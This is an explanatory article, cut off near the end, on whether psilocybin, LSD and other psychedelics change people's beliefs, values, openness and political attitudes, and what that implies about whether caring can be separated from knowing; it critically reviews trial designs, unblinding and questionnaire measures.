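# Psychedelics as interventions that shift beliefs and values together

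## Psychedelics, and the question of whether caring can be separated from knowing

Classic psychedelics change perception, mood and the sense of self for several hours. They act mainly by activating the serotonin 2A receptor, a protein on nerve cells that normally responds to the chemical messenger serotonin. The best known are psilocybin (from *Psilocybe* mushrooms), LSD, DMT and mescaline (from the peyote and San Pedro cacti). Researchers have given these drugs to healthy volunteers and patients under supervision, and have also followed people who took them in ceremonies or at home. Several groups report that, weeks or months later, participants are more open to new ideas, feel closer to nature, or have changed their priorities, their politics or their view of what consciousness is.

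Some of the changes after a psychedelic session seem to be in what a person believes, and others in what they care about. Because a single session seems to change both, some readers take the findings as evidence that caring cannot be separated from knowing in the human brain.

### The drugs and the session

According to *Trip killers*, researchers widely accept that activation of the 2A receptor brings on the psychedelic state, although each of these drugs also binds to other receptors. LSD, for instance, stimulates dopamine receptors. The body turns psilocybin into psilocin, which produces the drug's effects and also blocks the protein that clears serotonin away.

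Ley, Holze and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative acute effects of mescaline, lysergic acid diethylamide, and psilocybin*, tested whether such differences show up in the experience. In a calm hospital room in Basel, 32 healthy volunteers each received LSD, psilocybin, mescaline and a placebo in random order, in four sessions at least ten days apart. Peak ratings did not differ significantly on any of the questionnaires between 100 micrograms of LSD, 20 milligrams of psilocybin and 500 milligrams of mescaline (a dose that only half the volunteers had). The effects lasted an average of 4.9 hours with psilocybin, 8.2 with LSD and 11.1 with mescaline, though LSD's effects lasted little more than four hours in one person and nineteen in another. The effects of DMT injected into a vein are much shorter, peaking within ten minutes and lasting about twenty, as *Classic Psychedelics in Pain Modulation*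 reports, unless a slow infusion prolongs them.

The doses in the Basel comparison are ordinary. Other sessions at the same hospital used 15 to 30 milligrams of psilocybin and up to 200 micrograms of LSD, according to *Motivation and retrospective appraisal of psychedelic study participation*.

A supervised session is a long day that looks uneventful from the outside. In *Safety, feasibility, tolerability, and clinical effects of repeated psilocybin dosing*, the protocol of a trial for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the participant arrives early for drug, alcohol and pregnancy tests and takes psilocybin by about ten o'clock. The participant then lies down with eyeshades and headphones while a fixed playlist runs, and a facilitator checks blood pressure, heart rate and temperature at set intervals. Effects build over the first hour and a half, peak in one or more waves until about three and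 a half hours, and subside by about five. Two staff members usually stay in the room. They are "non-directive", meaning they reassure the participant but do not interpret. *Psychedelics and Psychotherapy* notes that they may steer participants who talk a lot back to their own inner experience, and that at some centres a frightened participant can ask for a hand to hold. In the protocol *Digital Intervention for Psychedelic Preparation (DIPP)*, the visit takes about eight hours, and after a sobriety check a trusted companion takes the participant home.

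The drug is only part of what participants receive. In *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, a trial with cancer patients, participants met the session staff an average of three times before the first dose, for nearly eight hours in total, and discussed topics including what was meaningful in their lives. More meetings followed each session. An earlier psilocybin study by Griffiths and colleagues also included about eight hours of preparation, and *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* notes that its staff told volunteers the session could increase their personal awareness and insight. All 30 of those volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally. Researchers who want to know how psilocybin changed these people's outlook have to separate its effects from those of the conversations,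 and published descriptions often give too little detail to do this easily. The systematic review *Music Playlist Use in Clinical Trials of Psychedelic Assisted Psychotherapy* counted 34 studies that mention guides and only 14 that report details of the setting.

### What "lasting" means

Studies in this literature usually measure lasting change by comparing questionnaire answers from before the session with answers given weeks or months after it. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) asked people about the nature of reality before a psychedelic ceremony, then four weeks and six months after it. The cancer trial followed its patients for six months. Griffiths and colleagues surveyed their volunteers again at two months and at fourteen months, and the second of these is near the long end of the range.

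The drug has left the body long before any of these dates. LSD has a half-life in the blood of about three and a half hours in the Basel data, so roughly one per cent of the peak amount remains the next morning. Any change still present at four weeks is therefore a lasting effect of the session or the result of something that happened to the person afterwards. Some of these changes later fade. In the ceremony survey, fatalism, the belief that events are bound to turn out as they do, had risen at four weeks, but the increase had faded by six months, while other belief changes held.

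### Beliefs and values

A belief represents how things are, and it is correct or incorrect. Someone who thinks the pharmacy closes at eight is wrong if it closes at seven. A value is what a person wants or cares about, as shown by their choices, effort and stated priorities. Wanting the pharmacy to stay open late is a minor value, and an early closing frustrates that want without making it false.

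Philosophers call this contrast "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses this distinction to sort mental attitudes into belief-like ones, such as believing, suspecting and expecting, and desire-like ones, such as desiring, wishing and hoping. The desire-like attitudes are varied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes that people quickly disagree about whether a craving for gin and the goal of conquering the world are the same sort of state. A questionnaire on life priorities and a test of how hard someone will work for a reward may therefore give conflicting results even if both measure "values".

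A person can value something for its own sake, which gives it final value, or because they believe it serves something else, which gives it instrumental value. Suppose a man takes the number 12 bus across town every Sunday to see his sister. The bus has instrumental value for him because he believes it takes him to her, while his sister has final value. If she moved somewhere the bus doesn't go, he would soon lose interest in the bus but care about her as much as before. Because instrumental values depend on beliefs in this way, a survey that asked only how much the bus matters to him would record a large change in values after the move.

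Real questionnaires can also blur the line between belief and value. Timmermann and colleagues built a scale of thirteen statements about reality, consciousness and the self. Most are plainly statements of belief, such as that there is only one primary reality and it is physical. But one is that other realms of existence are "more important than everyday reality". Someone who agrees with it more strongly after a ceremony may have changed their view of what exists or of what matters, and the score doesn't show which.

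### Mystical-type experiences and broken blinds

Two further terms come up in nearly every study. A mystical-type experience is an experience of unity, sacredness and felt insight during a drug session, as scored by a questionnaire. Something faintly like it happens to people without drugs: a walker on a ridge at dawn feels at one with the landscape, loses track of the hour, and comes down convinced of having understood something that will not go into words. The usual instrument is the 30-item Mystical Experience Questionnaire. In *Lasting increases in trait mindfulness after psilocybin* participants filled it in about six hours after the dose, rating each item from 0 to 5. The items fall into four groups:

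- the mystical proper, with items on unity with something greater than oneself
- positive mood, with items such as "experience of ecstasy"
- loss of the usual sense of time and space
- the feeling that words cannot do the experience justice

*Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* follows the convention that a mystical experience is "complete" if a person scores at least 60 per cent of the maximum on all four of the questionnaire's subscales. The questionnaire records whether a person felt they had an insight, but it doesn't test whether the insight was true.

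Functional unblinding happens when participants in a blinded study work out from the drug's effects whether they received it. With psychedelics, those effects are hard to miss. Three hours into the Basel sessions, 96.7 per cent of the volunteers recognised the placebo, and no one mistook LSD or psilocybin for it. They were much worse at telling the drugs from one another, and only about half named psilocybin correctly. *Virtual reality and psychedelics* describes a trial of psilocybin for alcohol use disorder in which participants guessed their treatment correctly 93.6 per cent of the time at the first session and 94.7 per cent at the next. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which had checked whether the blinding held.

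Unblinding matters because people who know what they took also have hopes about it. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* points out that random assignment still guarantees that the average difference between the groups comes from the treatment, and that one may count the hopes as part of how the treatment works. But an effect that depends on hope may not last, and may not appear in people who hope for something else. Beliefs and values seem especially exposed to this problem. Timmermann and colleagues note that psychedelics make people more suggestible while the effects last, and a volunteer who has heard that the day may bring insight, and then spends five hours in an overwhelming state, has good reason to report some.

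### Separability

Separability is the claim that what a system knows and what it cares about can vary independently. The familiar human illustration is the smoker who knows the risks and does not care. She can quote the figures on lung cancer, she does not think that the doctors are lying or that she is an exception, and she lights another cigarette without regret. Her doctor, who gave up years ago, believes the same things about tobacco. If the description is accurate, the two women share their knowledge and differ in what they care about. (A smoker who badly wants to stop and keeps failing is a different case, since she does care.)

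Much of philosophy takes the smoker's case at face value. Hume wrote that reason is the slave of the passions, which *Direction of Fit* (2013) explains as the claim that no belief, even one about what is best to do, can make someone act without a desire or something like it. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* contrasts this with the view of theorists who posit "besires", single states that both represent the world and motivate. On their view, the smoker's knowledge may lack something that her doctor's has. Hume's claim is closely related to separability but does not entail it, since one could agree that every action needs a desire and still suspect that people's desires and beliefs are too entangled for either to change without the other.

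There is some biological support for the suspicion that caring can't be separated from knowing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolution spread an animal's values through the whole organism rather than putting them in a separate "value" module. His example is a bitter berry. The bad taste makes an animal spit the berry out, so it works as a valuation, but it is also an implicit prediction that the berry would make the animal ill. It is hard to say where the prediction stops and the dislike begins. A system like this, with no known separate part that stores its goals, is an integrated system.

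The same question arises about AI. Heylighen holds that language models, which learn from human text, do not separate knowledge from values either. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes both humans and deep-learning systems as less than fully modular; in a fully modular system, an engineer could change the goal without changing the knowledge. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose, from experiments on a code-writing model, that the model does not carry a stored goal forward as it writes but repeatedly works the goal out from its instructions.

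### The argument

The reasoning that leads from drug studies to a thesis about minds goes like this:

1. If caring were separable from knowing, an intervention could change one and leave the other as it was.
2. Psychedelics change both.
3. So in integrated brains, caring is not separable from knowing.

Premise 1 is a conceptual claim about what believing in separability commits a person to, and no experiment bears on it directly. Examining it means asking what "could" means and how much of "the other" must stay the same.

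Premise 2 is empirical and makes several claims. Both beliefs and values have to change, preferably in the same people after the same session. The drug has to cause the changes, rather than the hours of conversation, people's hopes when they know what they have taken, or the company at a ceremony. And the changes have to last beyond the session. Premise 2 is also partly conceptual, because someone must first decide which questionnaire answers count as beliefs and which as values, and whether a change in an instrumental value is enough.

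All of this carries over to the conclusion. A larger trial would not settle whether the conclusion follows from the two premises, because that is a question of logic. The phrase "integrated brains" adds another factual claim, that the human brain has no separate store of goals, which is a question for neuroscience.

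## Openness and personal values after psilocybin and LSD

Openness to experience is one of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. People who score high on it tend to have active imaginations, respond strongly to art and enjoy unfamiliar ideas. Psychedelic researchers have expected openness to rise more often than any other trait, and the best-known evidence that it does came from Johns Hopkins University in 2011. Later studies have made the effect less certain. If psychedelics do raise openness, whether that counts as a change in beliefs, in values or in neither depends on what the questionnaire items are about.

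### Openness after one high dose

MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths (2011), in *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin*, pooled two studies with a total of 52 volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. Every volunteer received 30 milligrams of psilocybin per 70 kilograms of body weight in one of two to five sessions, held at least three weeks apart. In the first study, which supplied 35 of the volunteers, the other sessions used methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. In the second, volunteers received four doses of psilocybin, from 5 to 30 milligrams, in rising or falling order, with a placebo session among them. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew in advance which session would include the high dose.

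The volunteers completed a 240-item personality inventory at screening and again one to two months after each session. On its scale, the average person scores 50 and about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. After the high dose, openness rose by 2.8 points on average (p = 0.023), and none of the other four traits changed significantly. That rise is small compared with the differences between people, but personality traits usually move by only one or two points per decade after age thirty, so a shift of that size within a couple of months would be unusual.

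The average combines two groups with very different results. Thirty volunteers met the questionnaire's standard for a "complete" mystical-type experience during the high-dose session, and their openness rose by 5.7 points. Openness fell by 1.2 points among the other 22, which was not a statistically significant change. About sixteen months after the high dose, the mystical group was still 4.2 points above its starting level, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.050), while the others had returned to theirs. Openness normally falls by about one point per decade as people age, so the remaining gain was about as large as four decades of ordinary decline.

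The researchers controlled who took which drug and when, but not who had a mystical experience. People who are eager for change, or easily absorbed in inner experience, may be more likely both to have one and to become more open over the following year. The mystical experience may therefore have increased openness, or it may only have been more common among people who were already likely to become more open.

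MacLean and colleagues could rule out one version of this worry, because volunteers who went on to have a mystical experience had not started out more open than the others (the correlation was only 0.12). But in *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, a study of psilocybin given during a meditation retreat, people who were more open and optimistic beforehand felt more "oceanic boundlessness", a questionnaire term for a blissful state in which the self seems to lose its boundaries.

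The mystical score may also partly reflect how strong the drug's effects were overall. The rise in openness correlated with the mystical score at 0.42, with the score for visual effects at 0.41, and with the score for dread at 0.31. MacLean and colleagues found that the mystical score explained a further 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in openness after they accounted for each rival measure in turn. This is weak evidence, from 52 people, that the mystical content matters in its own right.

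A blog post written soon after the paper appeared, *Does psilocybin cause changes in personality?*, raises a more basic objection. MacLean and colleagues argued that the drug caused the rise because openness did not change significantly in 30 volunteers after a first session with a placebo, methylphenidate or a very low dose. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the groups differ. The comparison group was smaller, so a real rise was easier to miss, and the paper gives no average for it. Openness could in principle have risen as much in the comparison group as it did after psilocybin. A direct test would compare the people who happened to get psilocybin first with those who got something else first.

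The post also argues in the study's favour that volunteers who simply believed psilocybin would make them better people should have reported improvements in the other traits too, but the volunteers didn't. This doesn't rule out expectations about openness in particular. The volunteers were also unusual, with an average starting openness score of about 64, higher than nine in ten of the people used to set the scale. By the sixteen-month follow-up everyone had taken psilocybin, so there was no untreated group to compare them with.

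### Looking for the rise again

The first of the two pooled studies had shown no significant change in personality when analysed alone. Schmid and Liechti note this for the follow-ups at two and fourteen months in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, and *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* also reports it. The studies were pooled to detect changes that a smaller sample would miss, so this does not contradict the pooled result. However, the effect reported in 2011 was too small to stand out in the first sample and needed a new sample to confirm it.

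One apparent confirmation came from *LSD-induced entropic brain activity predicts subsequent personality change* (Lebedev, Kaelen and colleagues, 2016). The researchers gave 19 healthy adults 75 micrograms of LSD by injection on one day and salt water on another, in balanced order, and scanned their brains on both days. They used the scans to calculate "sample entropy", a measure of how unpredictable the brain signal is from one moment to the next. Openness was higher two weeks after LSD, and it rose most in the people whose brain signals had been most unpredictable under the drug. Participants' hopes are less likely to affect a brain measure than a questionnaire. But the entropy score measures how strongly a person responded on the day, and doesn't explain why they later answered the personality questionnaire differently.

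Two weeks is also an early follow-up, and the design suits short-lived effects better than lasting ones. According to the Beckley Foundation (2016), which helped to run the research, volunteers filled in the inventory once at the start and once two weeks after each session. Those who took LSD first had therefore already had the drug when they answered the "after placebo" questionnaire. If LSD's effect on openness lasts, it carries over into their placebo scores and shrinks the measured difference between LSD and placebo.

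Schmid and Liechti gave 16 volunteers a single oral dose of 200 micrograms of LSD at the University Hospital Basel and measured their personality before the dose, about a month after it and at least a year after it. Average openness was 33.4, 33.7 and 33.0 respectively, on a scale that runs to 48. Schmid and Liechti suspect that the rise seen two weeks after LSD in an earlier study was temporary, and note that most of the volunteers who showed it already had significant experience with the drug.

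The Basel study may have found no rise in openness because few of its volunteers had mystical experiences. Only two of the 16 had a complete one, compared with 67 per cent of those who took psilocybin in the Johns Hopkins studies. If openness rises only in people who have such an experience, it could have risen in only those two. The difference may also lie in the people and the setting. The Basel researchers paid their volunteers, who were mostly university students, and suggested nothing to them about lasting benefits. The Johns Hopkins volunteers were unpaid, and their spiritual habits and long preparation could have encouraged both the mystical experiences and the later answers about openness. The Basel study was also so small that it could easily have missed a rise of the size that MacLean and colleagues reported.

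A randomised trial at Imperial College London compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, in 59 people with moderate to severe depression. The 30 patients in the psilocybin group received two 25-milligram doses three weeks apart and took placebo capsules every day. The 29 in the escitalopram group took the antidepressant every day for six weeks, at 10 milligrams and then 20. They also received one milligram of psilocybin on each of the two dosing days, too little to have much effect. Both groups had the same eleven sessions of psychological support, which drew on a therapy that teaches people to accept difficult feelings. The researchers also collected data on authoritarianism and metaphysical beliefs.

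Weiss, Ginige and colleagues (2023), in *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, had predicted that openness would rise with psilocybin but not with escitalopram. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rose by 0.23 points with psilocybin and 0.28 with escitalopram. No trait differed significantly between the groups. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the psychological support caused the rise, because a meta-analysis they cite of 81 studies found that antidepressants like escitalopram don't normally raise openness. Recovery from depression may also have helped, since people who are less depressed may be more interested in music and new ideas. At six months, only 46 patients replied, an administrative error had dropped three of the openness items, and the rise was no longer significant in either group.

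In an earlier Imperial trial, patients' openness rose by about 0.44 standard deviations, twice the rise in the randomised trial. These patients had treatment-resistant depression, and all of them knew they were getting psilocybin. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the patients' hopes may account for part of the difference, and that people who start out more ill have more room to change. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, the report on the earlier trial, also describes no association between openness and any of its measures of mystical experience during the session, which covered bliss, unity, insight and spiritual experience.

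Published papers disagree about whether a later Johns Hopkins study, which combined psilocybin with meditation and other spiritual practice, found a change in personality. Schmid and Liechti cite it as finding no change after six months, while Weiss and colleagues cite it among the studies in which openness rose.

A trial at King's College London could isolate the drug's effect better than any of these. Its researchers randomly assigned 89 healthy volunteers to a single dose of 25 milligrams of psilocybin (30 people), 10 milligrams (30) or starch capsules (29), and followed them for twelve weeks. Nobody switched groups, so the placebo group's final answers could show how scores change over three months without the drug. Preparation was also light, with one group session on the day before dosing. COMPASS Pathways, which makes the formulation, paid for the trial.

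Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, found no significant difference in openness between psilocybin and placebo. Eight days after a 25-milligram dose, the change in openness on the 48-point scale was 1.23 points higher with psilocybin than with placebo (95 per cent confidence interval −0.25 to 2.71). By day 85, openness had fallen by 0.28 points with psilocybin and 0.71 with placebo, a difference of 0.43 (interval −1.28 to 2.13). The 10-milligram group ended 1.10 points ahead of placebo. All of these differences lean towards more openness, but the intervals include zero as well as a true rise of a point or two.

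Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues consider why they did not replicate the earlier result. About 37 per cent of their volunteers had taken psilocybin before, whereas none of MacLean's had. Their volunteers also started out unusually open, scoring 34.4 against a published norm of 26.5, but so did the volunteers in earlier studies. Because openness did not differ between the groups, the researchers did not test one part of the 2011 claim, that openness rises in the volunteers who have the strongest experiences.

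The evidence for a general rise in openness is weak. The rise appears in studies without a lasting control group, and when there was such a group, the rise was no larger than with an antidepressant. There may be a small general rise, and a larger one is still possible in people who have a mystical-type experience. The evidence for that larger rise comes mainly from one pooled analysis, and researchers could not assign people to have such an experience.

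### Reports of changed values

In early trials of psychedelics under supportive conditions, 50 to 80 per cent of participants claimed lasting benefits to their personality, values, attitudes or behaviour, according to MacLean and colleagues. Surveys show that users of hallucinogens place more value on spirituality, concern for others and the environment than users of other illegal drugs do. MacLean and colleagues caution that this difference may only reflect who chooses to take which drug.

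Some of these studies both tested personality and asked people how they had changed, and the results often differed. In 1967 McGlothlin and colleagues reported on 24 graduate students who had taken 200 micrograms of LSD three times. The controls took amphetamine or a very low dose of LSD. Six months later, more of the LSD group than of the controls said that their personality had changed and that they appreciated music and art more. But a long series of personality and creativity tests, taken before and after, showed no relevant change.

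The Basel volunteers, whose openness stayed about the same, gave similar answers fifty years later. They completed the Persisting Effects Questionnaire, which asks people to rate lasting changes they attribute to the drug. A year after the LSD session, the average rating was 39 per cent of the maximum for positive changes in attitude to life or self, and 28 per cent for altruistic or other positive social effects. Ten of the 14 people who completed the questionnaire placed the session among the ten most meaningful experiences of their lives. Because there was no untreated group, the researchers could only test these ratings against zero, meaning no change. Schmid and Liechti accept that expectations alone might explain them.

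The King's College trial included a placebo group. On days 8 and 85, its volunteers completed the Life Changes Inventory, which researchers developed to record how people's values and attitudes change after a near-death experience. Volunteers rate how much each of 50 things a person might care about or feel has changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased), and the overall score is the average of the ratings. On day 85 the placebo group averaged 0.10 and the 25-milligram group 0.47, a difference of 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.55). A volunteer would score about 0.47 by marking a one-step increase on 23 or 24 of the 50 items and no change on the rest, and 0.10 by marking a one-step increase on only five.

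The 25-milligram group scored 0.66 on concern for others and the placebo group scored 0.15, a difference of 0.51 (0.25 to 0.77). The psilocybin groups also reported greater appreciation of life, self-acceptance, sense of purpose and spirituality than the placebo group. Concern with worldly achievement fell in both psilocybin groups, but by day 85 only the 10-milligram group differed significantly from placebo. Religiousness did not change. At day 8, concern with social and planetary values had risen slightly more in the 25-milligram group than in the placebo group, but this difference was gone by day 85.

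The uneven pattern is some evidence that the volunteers weren't ticking "increased" out of general enthusiasm, since they would then have ticked it for religion and the state of the planet too. But the pattern also fits the popular belief that psychedelics make people more spiritual, kinder and less interested in career success, without making them more likely to go to church. Someone who holds that belief could give the same answers without having changed.

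Volunteers who felt more oceanic boundlessness during the session reported more change in their values, with a correlation of 0.51 on day 8 and 0.31 on day 85. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues conclude from a statistical mediation analysis that this blissful state accounts for part of the drug's effect on the inventory. As with MacLean's mystical group, however, the study did not assign people to have the experience. Both scores are also self-reported, so a person who tends to describe things very positively would score high on both.

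### Asking twice and asking once

In the King's College trial, participants' measured openness after the drug stayed level with placebo, but they reported that their values had changed. One reason is that the two results come from different kinds of measurement.

Researchers measured openness by comparing volunteers' descriptions of themselves before and after the session, so volunteers did not need to remember their earlier answers or judge whether they had changed. Volunteers completed the Life Changes Inventory only after the session, and its score is their own estimate of the change.

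To make that estimate, people have to compare how they are now with how they were some weeks earlier. Few can do that from memory alone, and they are likely to fill in the gaps with what they think such an experience does to a person. Suppose a woman says before a week-long silent retreat that she phones her mother about twice a week, and says the same three months later. She sincerely answers yes when asked whether the retreat has made her a more attentive daughter, even though her first two answers show no change.

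Functional unblinding would push these estimates in the same direction. Volunteers given psilocybin would have known from its effects that they had taken it, and Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues think it very likely that they did. On the inventory, volunteers then reported how they had changed since the psilocybin experience, but those given placebo had no such experience to think back on. The low placebo score may therefore reflect the lack of an experience to credit with change, as well as a lack of change. The 10-milligram and 25-milligram groups gave almost identical answers, which would fit an effect of knowing that one had taken psilocybin, but also a real drug effect that reaches its ceiling at a fairly low dose.

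Before-and-after scores can err the other way and miss a real change. Personality questionnaires ask about broad, long-standing habits, and twelve weeks may be too short for someone to revise their view of those habits. People's standards can also shift. A man who becomes more aware of other people's troubles may judge his own kindness more harshly and give himself the same score as before, even though he now behaves more kindly and would be right to say he had changed.

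The two questionnaires also measure different things, since openness to art and ideas is different from caring about other people. A person could become kinder without becoming more imaginative, so the openness and values results do not by themselves contradict each other.

The volunteers in the trial also completed the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire and a scale of social responsibility before and after the session, and the groups did not differ on either. These scales cover some of the same subjects as the Life Changes Inventory, including some on which the psilocybin groups reported change. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues say this calls into question whether the inventory is a valid measure of change, and add that nobody has validated it for psychedelic experiences. Differences in subject matter can't easily explain why reported concern for others rose while empathy scores stayed the same. Shifting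 standards or a sample too small to detect a modest rise still could. But the simpler explanation is that some of the reported change in values came from how people thought about the session.

Ratings by people who know the participants offer a partial check on self-reports, because they don't depend on introspection. The evidence from them is mixed. MacLean and colleagues note that in the first Johns Hopkins study, ratings by volunteers' romantic partners, friends and colleagues agreed with the volunteers' own accounts of positive change. But a partner who has heard a lot about the experience is not a neutral judge. In studies of people who took psychedelics in ceremonies, reviewed by Weiss and colleagues, participants rated themselves as considerably more extraverted afterwards, but people who knew them did not report the same change.

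Behaviour would be even better evidence. In interviews after psilocybin treatment for treatment-resistant depression, almost half of the patients described major changes in how they lived, such as in their diet, smoking or drinking. Others could check such changes, but here the evidence is again the patients' own description.

### Beliefs and wants in the questionnaires

Even if openness and values did change, it matters whether each questionnaire measures beliefs or values, because premise 2 of the separability argument requires both to change. The inventory that MacLean and colleagues used divides openness into six facets, and a sample item from each shows the kind of statement volunteers rated.

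| Facet | Sample item | What agreement expresses | Rose at Johns Hopkins, after a mystical experience | Rose in the earlier Imperial trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | "I have a very active imagination" | a description of one's own mind | yes | no |
| Aesthetics | "I am intrigued by patterns I find in art and nature" | an interest | yes | no |
| Feelings | "I experience a wide range of emotions and feelings" | a description of one's own mind | yes | no |
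| Ideas | "I often enjoy playing with theories or abstract ideas" | an enjoyment | yes | no |
| Values | "I consider myself broad-minded and tolerant of other people's lifestyles" | a description of oneself, with a moral attitude behind it | yes | yes |
| Actions | "I think it's interesting to learn and develop new hobbies" | an interest | no | yes |

None of these items is a belief about the outside world. The items for aesthetics, ideas and actions come close to wants, because they describe what someone likes or finds interesting. The items for fantasy and feelings describe how a person's mind works, and someone could become more imaginative without believing or wanting anything new. The Values facet measures values less than its name suggests, since a person may tolerate other ways of living without caring more about anything. Weiss and colleagues describe it as a measure of how liberal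 or conservative someone is.

The two studies also differ in which facets of openness changed. At Johns Hopkins, openness to actions, the readiness to try new things, was the only facet that did not rise significantly more in the mystical group than in the other volunteers. In the earlier Imperial trial, it was one of only two facets that rose. A drug that reliably changed what people want to do should have changed this facet in both studies.

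A rise in openness would be poor evidence that beliefs and values change together, because being more willing to change one's mind is different from having changed it. Greater openness might still matter indirectly, since people who are more willing to entertain strange ideas may come to believe some of them, and people who are more interested in new hobbies may come to care about one.

The Life Changes Inventory comes closer to measuring values, but it too mixes them with beliefs. Concern for others and concern with worldly achievement are about what a person wants. Self-acceptance is partly a judgement about oneself, which may be right or wrong. Spirituality and religiousness combine views about what exists with devotion to it, and someone searching for a sense of purpose may want to find one or may have come to believe that life has one. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues describe the same scores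 as changes in "values" in some places and in "beliefs" in others, and either word fits some of the items.

Even when an item is plainly about wants, a volunteer's answer expresses a belief about her own values, and that belief may be mistaken. Psilocybin could raise her score on concern for others by making her care more about other people, or by convincing her that she does. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because empathy scores in the same trial did not change. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to count something she does for other people, such as the hours she spends helping a neighbour, starting before she took the drug.

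## Political attitudes after psychedelic use

Many people in the 1960s counterculture believed LSD would make users less obedient and less warlike, and researchers have since studied whether psychedelics change people's politics. The question bears on whether beliefs and values are separable, because a political opinion usually combines a view of how society works with a view of what it should be like. A drug that changed people's politics would therefore seem to change beliefs and values together.

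### People who already use psychedelics

In 2017 Nour, Evans and Carhart-Harris published a survey of people who had tried psychedelics, cocaine or alcohol. People who reported more psychedelic use tended to hold more liberal views and score lower on authoritarianism, which here means approval of obedience and social conformity. Authoritarianism scores were also lower among people who reported more "ego dissolution" (the feeling that the boundaries of the self are disappearing) during their most intense psychedelic experience.

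The survey measured drug use and politics at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Nour told PsyPost that liberal people may be more likely to try psychedelics. Something else could also lead to both, such as living in a student town where the drugs are easy to find and most people vote left. Evans told Vice that ego dissolution seems to be important to how people might change. But people who were already unconventional may take larger doses, or may be more willing to describe their experience as a loss of self.

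An older comparison suggests that self-selection explains at least part of the pattern. In 1971 McGlothlin and Arnold compared people who had received LSD as a medical treatment, people who had taken it on their own, and people who had never taken it. Only those who had taken it on their own were more in favour of individual freedom and a liberal foreign policy than those who had never taken it. In Scientific American's *There's No Good Evidence That Psychedelics Can Change Your Politics or Religion*, Johns Hopkins researchers Matthew Johnson and David Yaden read this as a sign that medical treatment with psychedelics does not change political views. That is a little too strong, since the comparison may have missed a small difference, but the result does count against the idea that LSD makes people liberal wherever they take it.

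### Seven patients in London

Researchers have to measure political views both before and after psychedelic use to separate the drug's effect from the politics of the people who choose it. *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin* (Lyons and Carhart-Harris, 2018) reports such measurements for seven men from the earlier Imperial College trial for treatment-resistant depression. The men took 10 milligrams of psilocybin as a safety dose and 25 milligrams a week later, knowing what they were taking. The sample was small because the researchers added the political questionnaire late in the trial. Seven healthy people of similar age, who received neither the drug nor the psychological support, answered the same questions at the same intervals.

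The questionnaire has five statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A person's score is the average of the five ratings.

- "People who break the law should be given stiffer sentences"
- "Young people today don't have enough respect for traditional values"
- "The law should always be obeyed, even if a particular law is wrong"
- "Schools should teach children to obey authority"
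- "Organizing public meetings to protest against the government should not be allowed"

One week after the second dose, the patients' average had fallen from 2.89 to 2.43, about as much as if each man had moved one step towards disagreement on two of the five statements. Six patients answered again after seven to twelve months, and their average was 2.27.

Lyons and Carhart-Harris report the fall at one week as significant (p = 0.039), but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for change in only one direction and so halves the p-value. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, −0.07 to 0.99, includes zero. At the later follow-up, the fall was not significant even on the one-tailed test (p = 0.065). They call it a "trend" and suggest that the study was too small to detect it. They may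 be right, but chance can also easily produce misleading results in a study that small.

The control group is weaker evidence for a drug effect than it seems. Its average fell only from 2.40 to 2.31, which was not significant, but the researchers did not test whether the patients had changed more than the controls. They compared the two groups' scores at each date and found no significant differences. Five of the seven controls were women, while all the patients were men. The patients' scores also started unusually high and fell to about where the controls' scores had been from the start. This could happen by chance without any drug, because a small group that happens to score high once tends to score closer to the average the next time.

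Lyons and Carhart-Harris say that the caring treatment may have contributed to the political change, or that the change may have been a by-product of recovery from depression. The fall in authoritarianism did not correlate with the improvement in mood, but seven patients are too few to rule out a connection.

The result nevertheless attracted attention beyond psychiatry. Eddie Jacobs, an Oxford bioethicist, asked whether it would be ethical to give patients a drug that might change their core beliefs, and Johnson and Yaden wrote their article in reply. Besides criticising the statistics, they object that the five statements do not correspond to any party. Left-wing and right-wing governments have both been authoritarian, and many people across the political spectrum would reject the idea that one must obey even a wrong law. They also doubt that psychedelics could change political views indirectly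 by increasing openness, since openness accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in liberal views. A rough calculation supports their doubt. That 2 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, the average rise in openness reported at Johns Hopkins in 2011 would shift political views by about 0.04 standard deviations, too little to notice.

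### Three more data sets

In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) used the same five statements as the earlier study, but with far more people. Lyons and Carhart-Harris worked on both studies. Authoritarianism did not change significantly after psychedelic use in any of the three datasets they analysed.

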